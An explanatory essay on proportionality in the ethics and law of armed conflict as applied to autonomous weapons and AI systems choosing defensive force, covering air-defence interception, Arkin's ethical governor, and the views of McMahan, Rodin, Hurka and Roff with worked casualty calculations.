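# Proportionality and Casualty Estimation When AI Systems Choose Defensive Force

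## What proportionate defensive force is, and when a machine chooses it

Proportionality requires that the harm done by force not be excessive relative to the good it secures. It limits the force that people may use in self-defence, police in enforcing the law, and armies in war, and it applies to defenders as well as aggressors. Until recently, only humans made these decisions. Armed forces now delegate some of them to machines, and researchers have begun to test general-purpose AI models as decision-makers in simulated wars.

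When an armed drone flies towards a city, an air-defence system can either launch an interceptor (a missile or projectile fired to destroy an incoming weapon) or hold its fire. The drone may hit an apartment block if the system holds its fire, but a successful interception drops pieces of both machines on streets where people live. Falling debris does injure people. The *Indiscriminate Fire Report* (2026), published by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an advocacy group, put injuries in Israel during Iran's missile and drone campaign at over 7,000 and attributed most of them to fragments, interception debris and the rush to shelter. That grouping does not separate injuries caused by pieces of the attackers' weapons from those caused by pieces of the defenders' interceptors.

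### Necessity, liability and two kinds of proportionality

In *Proportionate Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan separates two comparisons that legal writers often conflate. Necessity compares a defensive act with the other ways of averting the same threat, including retreat, and requires the least harmful means that would avert it. A woman who can escape a man with a knife by stepping indoors and locking the door may not shoot him. Proportionality compares the act with doing nothing. A defender whose act fails only the necessity test can avert the threat another way, but one whose act fails the proportionality test may have to submit to the harm.

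McMahan adds that a defensive act can be unnecessary even if it is the most likely to work, when an alternative is only slightly less likely to work and would do much less expected harm to bystanders. On that reasoning, an air defence system might have to wait until the drone is over a river, even if the shot is somewhat harder there.

A person is liable to a given harm if they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to suffer it. The man with the knife is liable to a blow that stops him, but the neighbour standing behind him is not. Narrow proportionality is the limit on how much harm a person can be liable to. In McMahan's example, killing someone is the only way to prevent him from giving a vicious pinch. Killing him would be necessary but disproportionate, so the victim would have to put up with the pinch. The limit need not equal the harm threatened. A person who is torturing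 someone can be liable to be killed if nothing else will stop him, even though death is worse than the torture.

Wide proportionality is the limit on harm to people who are not liable to it. A shopkeeper may shoot a robber who is about to kill him, but not if the bullet will probably go on to kill two people in a bus queue. McMahan requires a "lesser-evil" justification for harming such people. The harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm done, not just slightly greater, and the people who would otherwise suffer it must not be liable to it either.

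An unmanned drone carries nobody who could be liable to harm, and the people under the debris have done nothing to lose their rights. So the opening case is almost entirely a question of wide proportionality. That changes if the object on the radar turns out to have a crew.

### A war and a single attack

States apply proportionality at two scales. A government deciding whether to go to war must judge whether the war's total destruction would be proportionate to the good it would do. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, stress that no one can judge this well, because it requires forecasting deaths on every side, economic damage and unintended consequences. A commander deciding whether to launch a single attack faces a smaller question about the civilians near the target.

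International lawyers judge whether an attack is proportionate separately from the reasons for the war. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a discussion among experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross and Université Laval. Some of them warned against letting the reasons for a war, such as self-defence, affect the judgement of a particular attack, because victory, if counted, would seem to outweigh any number of civilian deaths. A country under unlawful attack is therefore allowed no more harm to bystanders in each attack than its enemy is.

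A single attack can still include many shots. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, explains that when the value of hitting one target depends on hitting others, as with a set of anti-aircraft sites, commanders should assess the whole set together. They must then count the harm across the whole set as well as the advantage. If stopping one drone in a swarm is worth little unless the battery stops the rest, the city's defence that night is plausibly one attack, and the harm from all of its debris must be included.

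### The legal test

*Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets the rule for single attacks. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In law, such unintended harm is called incidental harm. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimize incidental harm, and refrain if the harm would be excessive. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break the rule, which assumes that someone is still watching after launch.

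All of this applies to defenders too. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", and its third paragraph extends the rules to air warfare that may affect civilians on land. Shooting down an enemy drone over a city fits both descriptions. Lawyers dispute the limits of the term, and the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that Article 49 alone cannot settle them, but the article's wording does not exempt interception. The Protocol's definition of a civilian does not mention nationality, so on its plain wording a defender's own citizens count when fragments fall on them.

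The ICRC notes in its online casebook that some important air powers have never joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel are two of them. The proportionality rule still binds them as customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found in their study of that law that state practice has made the rule binding in both international and non-international conflicts.

Gillard takes "expected" in the proportionality rule to mean reasonably foreseeable. A harm counts if a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen it, given the information the attacker had or could reasonably have obtained. Philosophers call such a standard evidence-relative because it depends on what there was reason to believe at the time, not on how things turned out. How likely the harm is matters separately, in deciding how much weight to give it. For example, anyone can foresee that cluster munitions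 may kill civilians, but the likelihood depends on how many bomblets fail to explode and where they land.

The harm need not be immediate either. Gillard counts harm that would not have happened without the attack, unless another party inflicts it and it does not arise from the attack's physical effects. Executions in reprisal for an attack therefore do not count, but harm from a warhead that an interceptor knocks down onto a different street would seem to.

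The word "anticipated" means that the advantage is also an expectation. Most of the ICRC's experts tied the word "concrete" to likelihood, and some held that an advantage should be weighed by both its size and its probability. A 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander is in a building adds to the value of striking it, but less than his confirmed presence would. One suggestion was that an advantage below some threshold of probability should not count, however large it would be.

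For "excessive" there is no such gloss. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* observes that the law supplies no objective standard for it.

### Estimate, advantage, judgement

Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, follows other writers in splitting the proportionality test into three parts: an estimate of civilian harm, an assessment of military advantage, and a judgement whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people, or people and software, can perform the parts separately. A commander already relies on analysts for the estimate and can still make a valid judgement.

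A casualty estimate is a prediction, made before anyone uses force, of how many civilians it will kill or injure. Zając considers this the part of judging proportionality best suited to machines, because he sees it as mostly physics. Software already helps to predict, for example, whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge will bring down the inhabited building beside it. He would also count slower deaths, such as those of people who cannot call an ambulance after a strike has cut off the power. His confidence seems well placed for the effects of blast and fragments, but less so for knowing who is in the area, which an estimate also requires.

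Military advantage can rarely be expressed as a number. Zając points out that commanders can seldom work out how many lives an attack will save, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol confined the advantage to ground gained and enemy forces weakened. Air defence is unusual because its main purpose is to keep people in the city alive, though destroying a drone also weakens the enemy slightly. Participants in the ICRC's meeting gave protecting civilians as an example of a military advantage. Once that counts, there are lives to count on both sides of the proportionality test, and a machine that can add and subtract may appear able to perform all of it.

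The law does little to settle when harm to civilians is excessive. Zając discusses an example from the legal scholar Gary Solis, in which an American captain with two wounded men was taking fire from a building that he knew held a mother and her child. After trying other ways to get the occupants out, he fired missiles into the building and killed them both. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a state must give its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equal weight. By that standard, if the wounded men would have died without evacuation, the captain's choice was acceptable, but it would not have been if the building had held two mothers with two children each. Others would weigh the lives differently. The law also tends to resolve doubtful cases in the attacker's favour, while the legal philosopher Adil Haque would resolve them against the attacker.

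### How much of the choice the machine makes

An interceptor battery in automatic mode makes a narrow choice very quickly. Its operators decide beforehand which kinds of object to treat as hostile. The software then compares radar tracks with those settings and launches an interceptor at any match, unless someone intervenes. The people who sited the battery and switched on automatic mode may have weighed the danger from debris, but the software does not.

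A drone that picks its own target has more latitude. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, describes an imaginary one in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). It circles an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it. Tests show that it recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for one. In an area with ten armoured vehicles and a hundred school buses, it could be expected to attack about ten of each.

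Trumbull proposes flying it at night, when the buses are empty, so that expected deaths fall steeply even though the error rate stays the same. This supports a point that Blanchard and Taddeo make against both defenders and critics of autonomous weapons. A weapon can be precise in itself but not proportionate, because proportionality depends on the setting and on what the attack is for.

The far end of the range is an AI model (a general-purpose trained system such as a large language model) that recommends or orders force. Such a model can take in reports, estimate casualties, describe the advantage and assess whether the harm is excessive, all in one answer. When the model only recommends force, an officer still decides, but this is a weak safeguard if the officer has seconds to approve and no information beyond the model's output.

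### Four things the system has to guess

Whatever form the machine takes, it acts without knowing four things.

- Whether the threat is real. The object may be a decoy, a friendly aircraft or an airliner.
- Who is present, both where the drone is heading and where the debris would fall.
- What the weapon will do. The interceptor may miss, or it may break up the drone without setting off the warhead.
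- What happens if nothing is done. The drone might crash in a field or hit a hospital, and after a successful interception nobody finds out which.

An example with invented numbers shows how these enter the decision. Expected deaths are the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Let *p* be the probability that the drone is armed and hostile, *s* the probability that the interceptor stops it, *D* the expected deaths if a hostile drone gets through, and *F* the expected deaths from firing. Firing is then expected to save *p* × *s* × *D* lives and cause *F* deaths. With *p* at 0.9, *s* at 0.8, *D* at 5 and *F* at 0.5, it saves 3.6 lives and causes 0.5 deaths. If *p* is actually 0.1, it saves only 0.4 lives and still causes 0.5 deaths. If the object is an airliner, *F* is in the hundreds. Even the favourable result does not show that firing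 is proportionate, because neither McMahan's "substantially greater" nor the law's "excessive" specifies an acceptable ratio.

There are four positions on what a machine should do in this situation. The first is that it should take the option expected to save the most lives, since people on both sides of the choice matter equally. Defenders of individual rights object that each bystander has a claim not to be killed, and that saving more lives overall does not by itself override that claim. Zając and others would allow machines to use force within limits that people have set beforehand, such as a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. Opponents of any such delegation hold that no machine should weigh human lives, some because they believe an algorithm's decision to kill violates human dignity.

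## The case for acting on expected lives saved

Consequentialism is the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Consequentialists argue that if firing in defense leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire, then holding fire loses lives. Someone who dies because an air-defense battery let a drone through has lost as much as someone killed by debris from the interception, so a consequentialist does not treat doing nothing as a safe default.

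Suppose a drone has a 0.6 chance of reaching an apartment block, where it would kill 10 people. Holding fire then leads to 0.6 × 10 = 6 expected deaths. An interceptor stops the drone 8 times in 10, but its fragments kill an average of one person per launch. Firing reduces the expected deaths to 0.2 × 6 + 1 = 2.2, 3.8 fewer than holding fire.

Firing is still the better choice after a fairly large change to any one of these numbers. If only one number changes, firing is better as long as the drone's chance of reaching the block is above 0.125, the interceptor works more than one time in six, and its fragments kill fewer than 4.8 people per launch. Several errors at once could reverse the result, and the calculation assumes that the object is not an airliner.

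In this calculation, who makes the decision matters only if it changes the results. If waiting for an operator's approval cut the interceptor's success rate from 8 in 10 to 5 in 10, firing would result in 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4 expected deaths, and a consequentialist would want the machine to decide. If the operator caught enough mistakes to make up for the delay, a consequentialist would want the operator to decide instead.

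### Why Arkin expects machines to do better than soldiers

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the roboticist Ronald Arkin as their example of someone who defends autonomous weapons on consequentialist grounds. Arkin claims that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do in the same conditions, though not perfectly. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a later essay, says he should be judged on that comparison with the average soldier and not on his software, some of which was already out of date.

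In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin gives six reasons for his claim. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure what it is looking at. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It has no fear or anger. Its designers can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which may help explain why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could report abuses, and its presence might deter some of them.

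For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

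These figures show that soldiers' conduct could be much better, but they are not evidence that machines would do better. They also mostly concern cruelty and cover-ups, whereas an air-defence crew is more likely to make a mistake by misreading a radar screen.

Arkin's point about self-preservation is also weaker in air defence, because a ground robot that waits for better information risks only itself, while a battery that waits puts the people in the apartment block at risk.

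### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of what he calls an "ethical governor" and tested it in simulation, with funding from the US Army. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. It works in five steps.

1. Perception software assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set for the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
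2. The governor turns information about the scene into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders permit attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, and changing them takes special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission. A single breach blocks the attack.
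4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction from a human commander that requires force against this kind of target. Without one, the robot does not attack.
5. It estimates the harm and selects a weapon and a release point.

In the last step, the software takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target. Of the release points from which that weapon would work, it discards any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining point, it combines predicted damage to buildings with predicted casualties among non-combatants, combatants and friendly forces, then chooses the point with the lowest total.

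The software then compares that total with the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 justifies no incidental harm, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If the harm is too great, the software tries the next most effective weapon. If every weapon would cause too much harm, it blocks the attack.

The designers made up the weapon data for the demonstration. Against a small convoy, they gave a Hellfire missile a 20 per cent chance of success and a radius of 20 feet within which it would harm non-combatants. A 500-pound guided bomb had a 90 per cent chance and a radius of 2,000 feet. They set the radius for non-combatants at twice the radius for combatants, which adds a margin of safety.

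In one test, a simulated aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the aircraft found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor found a release point for the 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but would probably kill whoever was in the taxi.

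The governor accepts the first weapon that passes, even if another option has fewer expected deaths. In the taxi case, the bomb qualified, so the governor never evaluated the missile. With a radius of 20 feet, the missile might well have spared the taxi, but it probably would not have stopped the convoy. Whether that trade was worth making depends on how many people the convoy would have gone on to kill, but the governor has only the target's rank and no estimate of those deaths.

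The governor also treats holding fire as harmless. That is reasonable when a robot is hunting convoys, but much less so when it is defending a city. Under the same prohibitions, a governor attached to an air-defence battery would block the interception of a drone if the debris would damage a hospital, even if the drone was heading for a larger hospital. Arkin aims to save lives, but his design gives fixed prohibitions priority over the expected number of lives saved.

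A companion program would tell the operator why the robot refused to engage, and two people would then have to approve any use of the weapon. Communications of the ACM asked Arkin whether the Pentagon intended to use his design, and he said he gets "little or no feedback". The design assumes that the robot can tell combatants from non-combatants, which Arkin listed in 2010 among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

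DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded further work on the idea. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission, including the convoy by the hospital, and scoring its behaviour. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. Letters mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as deliberate efforts to reduce civilian harm. The paper reports no scores for any weapon.

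### When a safer weapon becomes a duty

If a machine could achieve the same military result as soldiers with fewer civilian deaths, a consequentialist would have to consider its use obligatory. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin writes that there may be a "moral imperative" to use such a machine. He borrows the phrase from Human Rights Watch's position on precision-guided munitions in cities. He thinks the organisation contradicts itself by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons before research has shown whether they would protect civilians better.

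The history of bombing gives the comparison some support. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, describes a 1944 raid in which American bombers dropped 376 bombs over a Japanese steelworks and hit the target area with one. In World War II, about half of American bombs typically fell more than 1,200 feet from the aiming point. Laser guidance cut that distance to 25 feet during the Vietnam War. A commander who had both kinds of bomb and used unguided ones beside a school would be killing people needlessly.

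The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders have a related duty not to expose their own forces to deadly risks that the mission does not require, and so should use unmanned aircraft where these work as well as manned ones. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) reports that he sees drones as another step in a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies. But a weapon can protect its operators while increasing the danger to civilians, in which case Strawser's duty would conflict with Arkin's.

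Simpson and Müller accept autonomous weapons only if civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from an all-human force and designers reduce that risk as far as is technically feasible. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might collapse, but the villagers are better off if it lowers their overall risk of drowning. Their argument does not depend on total welfare, so someone who rejects consequentialism can still accept a duty to use the safer weapon.

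A consequentialist also has to count effects beyond the battle. Arkin acknowledges concerns that autonomous weapons could spread, be given wider missions, or make governments more willing to go to war. A weapon that halved civilian deaths in each battle but made battles three times as frequent would raise total civilian deaths by half. Arkin believes there are good answers to these concerns, but testing a single weapon cannot provide them.

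Arkin's recommendations are cautious. In *Counterpoint* (2015), he supports a moratorium on development and deployment until researchers can establish whether the humanitarian benefit is achievable. After that, he would allow only specialised missions, in intense wars between states where the weapon is less likely to meet civilians, and alongside soldiers. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he wrote that ethical software fit for the battlefield was likely a decade or two away. The duty he describes therefore depends on performance that, by his own account, nobody had yet demonstrated.

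### Single acts and fixed rules

So far the argument has judged each launch by its own expected results, which is act consequentialism. Rule consequentialists instead look for the rule that would have the best results if defenders generally followed it, and judge each launch by that rule. Act and rule consequentialists both want fewer deaths, but they can disagree about a particular drone, because a rule that works well overall will sometimes give a worse result than breaking it would.

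The choice matters most when estimates are poor. Suppose most drones fly over ordinary streets, as in the earlier example, so that firing at each one saves 3.8 lives. Others fly over a full stadium, where fragments would kill 10 people on average instead of one. Firing there results in 0.2 × 6 + 10 = 11.2 expected deaths, 5.2 more than holding fire. We can compare four policies over 100 drones, including a case-by-case calculation that gets the answer wrong one time in five.

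| Policy | Net lives saved: 90 over streets, 10 over the stadium | Net lives saved: 10 over streets, 90 over the stadium |
|---|---|---|
| Case by case, always right | 342 | 38 |
| Case by case, wrong one time in five | 263 | −63 |
| Always fire | 290 | −430 |
| Never fire | 0 | 0 |

Calculating case by case is best when the estimates are perfect. With the poorer estimates, always firing is better in the first city and never firing is better in the second. Calculation beats always firing in the first city only if it is wrong less than about 13 per cent of the time. A consequentialist who doubts that the machine is that accurate has a reason to turn the calculation off.

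The best rule may be more specific than either of these. "Fire unless the drone is over a full stadium" would save all 342 lives in the first city, and following it requires a map and a match schedule instead of a new estimate of deaths for every drone. The rule still depends on estimates, but people can make and check them beforehand.

Act consequentialists reply that it makes no sense to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly save lives. That is fair if a defender can identify the exceptions. But a machine with a one-in-five error rate will also mistake many ordinary cases for exceptions, and letting it break the rule whenever it thinks it has found one brings back the case-by-case policy.

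Engineers already judge many systems by their overall record. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level". Their example is a malaria drug that ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets that standard, so regulators have to look at everyone who takes it. By the same reasoning, the outcome of one launch, even one that kills a bystander, does not show whether a battery's settings are right.

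These arguments don't show that fixed rules will always be better. Chapa describes a commander who chooses a plan expected to kill 10 civilians over one expected to kill 100, but the chosen plan kills 100 and the other would have killed 10. The choice was reasonable on the evidence but led to 90 more deaths. Chapa concludes that armed forces have a duty to improve their predictions by building better algorithms and training commanders to recognise when a system is likely to fail. As predictions improve, the harm from sticking to a crude rule increases.

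### Attackers, bystanders and weights

In a simple count of deaths, attackers count the same as everyone else. Suppose the object approaching the apartment block is a bomber with a crew of five, who die if the interceptor works. Firing then adds another 0.8 × 5 = 4 expected deaths, for a total of 6.2. Holding fire results in 6. By this count, the battery should let the bomber through, because its crew is large enough that firing leads to more expected deaths than holding fire.

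Rodin (2011) observes in *Justifying Harm* that if five or even fifty villains attacked one innocent victim, each would still be liable to be killed in the victim's defence. Harms to several attackers are not added together when judging whether they are liable, but harms to innocent people are added together when someone injures them as the lesser evil.

Consequentialists can reply by giving some deaths less weight than others. In the bomber case, firing is the better option if each crew member's death is weighted below 0.95. But a fixed weight does not solve the problem in general. If each attacker counts for a tenth of a victim, eleven attackers outweigh one victim, and if attackers count for nothing, a defender would be allowed to kill one to prevent a pinch.

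The weights therefore have to vary with the case. Chapa describes McMahan as comparing morally weighted goods with morally weighted harms. Rodin lists fourteen factors that bear on an attacker's liability, including the size and probability of the threat, the attacker's intention, and the attacker's responsibility for the threat. A radar track can provide some evidence about the threat's size and probability, but little or none about responsibility. Even so, Rodin argues that liability and lesser-evil justifications weigh largely the same factors in different ways, which gives the consequentialist some support.

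Weights can also address a complaint about how choosing by the sum spreads risk among innocent people. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times higher for the remaining million, leaving 11. The second policy is better on a simple count, but it endangers some people for the sake of others. Many would say it disregards the rights of those it endangers.

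The second policy prevents 37 deaths among the larger group and adds 8 among the smaller one. If each added death counts for more than about 2.1 prevented ones, the first policy is better. The same weight can apply to deaths from an interceptor's fragments. At a weight of three, firing at the original drone results in 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 weighted deaths, against 6 for holding, so the battery should fire. At a weight of five, firing results in 6.2, so it should hold. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether to fire.

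## The case from individual rights

Even if some deaths are given more weight than others, the decision still depends on a sum. Philosophers who start from individual rights think the sum leaves out a person's right not to be killed. In their view, a woman asleep beneath the interception has a right that the defender not kill her, and saving slightly more people than the fragments kill does not override it.

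This is the usual position in just war theory, the tradition of thought about when states may fight and how. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, calls the tradition deontological, meaning that it does not judge acts by their results alone. A war with the best overall outcome is still wrong if it lacks a just cause, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide, and a tactic with the best outcome can be wrong if it targets civilians. McMahan argues that even proportionality, which compares good effects with bad ones, depends partly on who suffers the harm and how it comes about.

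### Killing one to save one

In one of McMahan's examples, destroying a military target would save 20 civilians but kill 10 others as a side effect. He considers the strike disproportionate because killing people is harder to justify than letting others kill them.

McMahan then changes the case so that the strike kills no civilians but kills ten enemy fighters who also work as medics, each due to perform life-saving surgery on a civilian the next day. Ten civilians still die, because they miss their surgery. He thinks this strike is proportionate because it stops someone from saving those civilians but does not kill them. A forecast of civilian deaths would be the same for both strikes, with 20 people saved and 10 lost. Software that ranked options by that forecast could not apply McMahan's test, however accurate the forecast was.

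Killing one bystander to save one victim is more clearly unjustified. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan imagines a woman whom two attackers are trying to murder. She can kill both, which gives her a 99 per cent chance of survival and leaves her with a minor injury. Or she can stop them with certainty and without harming them, but this would kill a bystander. The second option is safer for her and causes one death instead of two. McMahan holds that she must choose the first because her attackers are liable to be killed and the bystander is not. The lesser-evil justification fails because her death would be about as bad as the bystander's, not substantially worse.

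When more lives are at stake, killing bystanders can become proportionate but still be unnecessary. Suppose ten attackers are about to kill 100 people. A rescuer could kill all ten, with a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone, or kill one attacker and two bystanders and be certain of saving everyone. McMahan thinks two deaths are proportionate to 100 lives, but he would still have the rescuer kill the ten attackers and accept the slightly lower chance of success. A machine that minimised total expected deaths would choose the second option, because it leads to three deaths and the first leads to about 11. If the machine counted only innocent deaths, it would choose the first option, which leads to one expected death rather than two.

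A defender should sometimes harm a bystander rather than an attacker. If the woman could stop a would-be murderer either by killing him or by painfully bruising a bystander, McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, says that defenders should avoid unnecessary "morally weighted harm". An attacker's broken arm counts for less than a bystander's, but the attacker's death can still count for more than a bystander's bruise.

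### Rodin's two forms of proportionality

Rodin treats liability and lesser evil as two forms of proportionality that share factors but use them differently. A person can be liable only if they bear some responsibility for the threat, while a lesser-evil justification instead requires a threatened harm of some size and likelihood.

The number of crew aboard the bomber does not protect them if each is liable, but Rodin does set a limit. He thinks that if freeing ten prisoners meant killing 500 guards, killing them could be wrong even if all 500 were liable. Each guard's death counts for less than an innocent person's, but 500 such deaths add up to a greater evil than leaving the ten prisoners captive.

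The two forms also differ in which benefits and losses count. An attacker who is a surgeon with five patients depending on him is no less liable to defensive force than any other attacker. But if a rescuer would injure a surgeon who was merely standing nearby, the effect on the patients counts. Even a lesser-evil argument cannot include every benefit. Rodin imagines a surgeon who drives through a town at 200 miles an hour to keep a promise to his wife, reasoning that if he kills a pedestrian, the organs will save a patient. Rodin excludes that benefit because it comes from the unintended harm itself. He applies the same principle to Israeli officials who suggested in 2008 that incidental harm in Gaza would discourage residents from supporting Hamas attacks. A program that added up all predicted benefits would count both the saved patient and the reduced support for attacks.

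Probability affects liability differently when the threat is to property than when it is to life. Rodin suggests that someone with a 50 per cent chance of causing $1,000 of damage is liable to only $500 of harm. But if a man forces another to play Russian roulette, the victim may kill him even if only one chamber in ten is loaded. Rodin's explanation is that nobody can compensate the dead, whereas a court can make good a financial loss afterwards.

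Rodin uses the same point to argue for stronger protection of bystanders. Someone who justifiably injures a bystander owes them compensation, and a bystander who dies can never receive it. Rodin observes that police may not shoot one bystander, even unintentionally, while saving one other person. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley from several people towards one, philosophers usually assume that justifying the one death requires saving five lives. Rodin thinks armies have allowed themselves far more latitude, perhaps because they discount the lives of foreigners, and that the rules for war should move much closer to the domestic ones.

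### Who is under the debris

In the earlier drone example, firing saves 4.8 people on average and kills one. That is better than the two-to-one ratio McMahan rejects and just short of the five-to-one ratio Rodin takes from the trolley problem. But the ratio does not show whether the people at risk from the fragments are the people the interceptor protects.

Suppose 1,000 people live in a northern district and 1,000 in a southern one. The drone could hit any building in the north but cannot reach the south. The battery can intercept it over either district, with the same chance of success and the same danger from fragments.

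| | Hold fire | Intercept over the north | Intercept over the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death for each northern resident | 6 in 1,000 | 2.2 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| Risk of death for each southern resident | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Counting deaths gives no reason to prefer either interception, but a concern for individual rights favors the one over the north. That launch can be justified to every resident there, because each of them is safer than if the battery had held fire. Firing over the south makes 1,000 people less safe in order to protect others.

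Rodin discusses a planner who knows that some people will die on a new road. He thinks building it can be justified partly because the drivers who bear the risk also gain from the road, choose to use it and can vote on how safe it should be. Residents of the north share in the benefit of the launch and may have a vote, but they have not chosen to be under a drone. Southerners may also have a vote, but they gain nothing from this launch. McMahan similarly thinks a benefit can offset an economic loss when it goes to the people who bear that loss.

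Sharing the benefit solves only part of the problem. A northerner killed by a fragment might have lived if the battery had held fire, and it would be little comfort to her family that the launch had improved her chances. The argument also depends on nobody knowing where the drone will land. If the software can predict that it will hit one tower, only the people in that tower gain from the launch, and their neighbours are in the same position as the southerners. With better tracking, fewer launches could therefore be justified to everyone underneath.

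If attacks are spread across a city, the city can reasonably reply that it should judge its air defence over a whole season. The people under the debris tonight may be the target tomorrow, and everyone is safer if the battery fires each time. This reply does not work for a village that is never attacked but lies under the usual path of interception.

### Soldiers' lives and machines' survival

Armed forces also shift risk from their own soldiers to civilians. Hurka gives roughly equal weight to a state's own soldiers and enemy civilians. A government may favour its own citizens somewhat, but soldiers have accepted a risk of death that civilians have not, and he thinks these two considerations roughly cancel out. A commander may therefore save two soldiers with a tactic that causes two more civilian deaths, but not with one that causes twenty more.

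McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, discusses this choice in the 1999 Kosovo war, where NATO pilots bombed from high altitude, out of range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire. The intervening forces suffered no casualties, but they identified targets less accurately and killed more civilians than they would have by flying lower. On Hurka's weighting, whether that was acceptable depends on how many pilots would have died at a lower altitude.

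An unmanned aircraft has no pilot whose life could be weighed against the lives of civilians. If it flies high to avoid being shot down and hits more civilians as a result, it saves only equipment. The equipment may matter because it will protect people later, as an air-defence battery does if it survives. But then the justification depends on those people's lives, and the defender has to show that losing the battery would endanger them.

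Lazar cites Nancy Davis, Helen Frowe and Jonathan Quong for the view that a person defending herself may also prefer her own interests even if the person threatening her is not liable. In an example from Robert Nozick that Rodin discusses, someone has thrown a man down a well, and he will crush the woman at the bottom unless she destroys him with a ray gun. He has done nothing wrong, and Rodin and McMahan hold that he is not liable. If she may kill him anyway, the reason must be that her own life is at stake, which would not apply to a robot in her place.

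Losing this permission matters little against ordinary attackers, because a third party may also kill a would-be murderer to save the victim. But it does matter when the people who would be harmed have done nothing to make themselves liable.

### Roff's argument about defensive war

Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, goes further and argues that a state should not fight even a clearly defensive war with autonomous weapons alone. She imagines one state unjustly threatening another, which can either give in or send an army of machines. She sets aside harm to bystanders and lesser-evil justifications. Sending the machines seems to have almost no downside, since the defending state loses no soldiers and the harm falls on the aggressor.

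Her first objection is that the machines change what the aggressor is threatening. Nobody can kill a machine, and the defending state's people are in danger only if the machines fail. She compares this with the law on defending property, which generally does not allow people to kill to protect their belongings.

Roff accepts that a state might answer that it is defending its territory and sovereignty. In that case, she says, it must consider the whole war and not only the first round. If the machines lose, human soldiers may have to fight next, against an enemy that the first round has changed. She writes the test as a sum over successive rounds, where *b* is the relevant benefit and *h* the harm in each:

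*P* = (*b*₁ − *h*₁) + (*b*₂ − *h*₂) + …

The war is proportionate only if *P* is at least zero. Following Hurka, she counts every foreseeable harm but only the benefits connected to the just cause.

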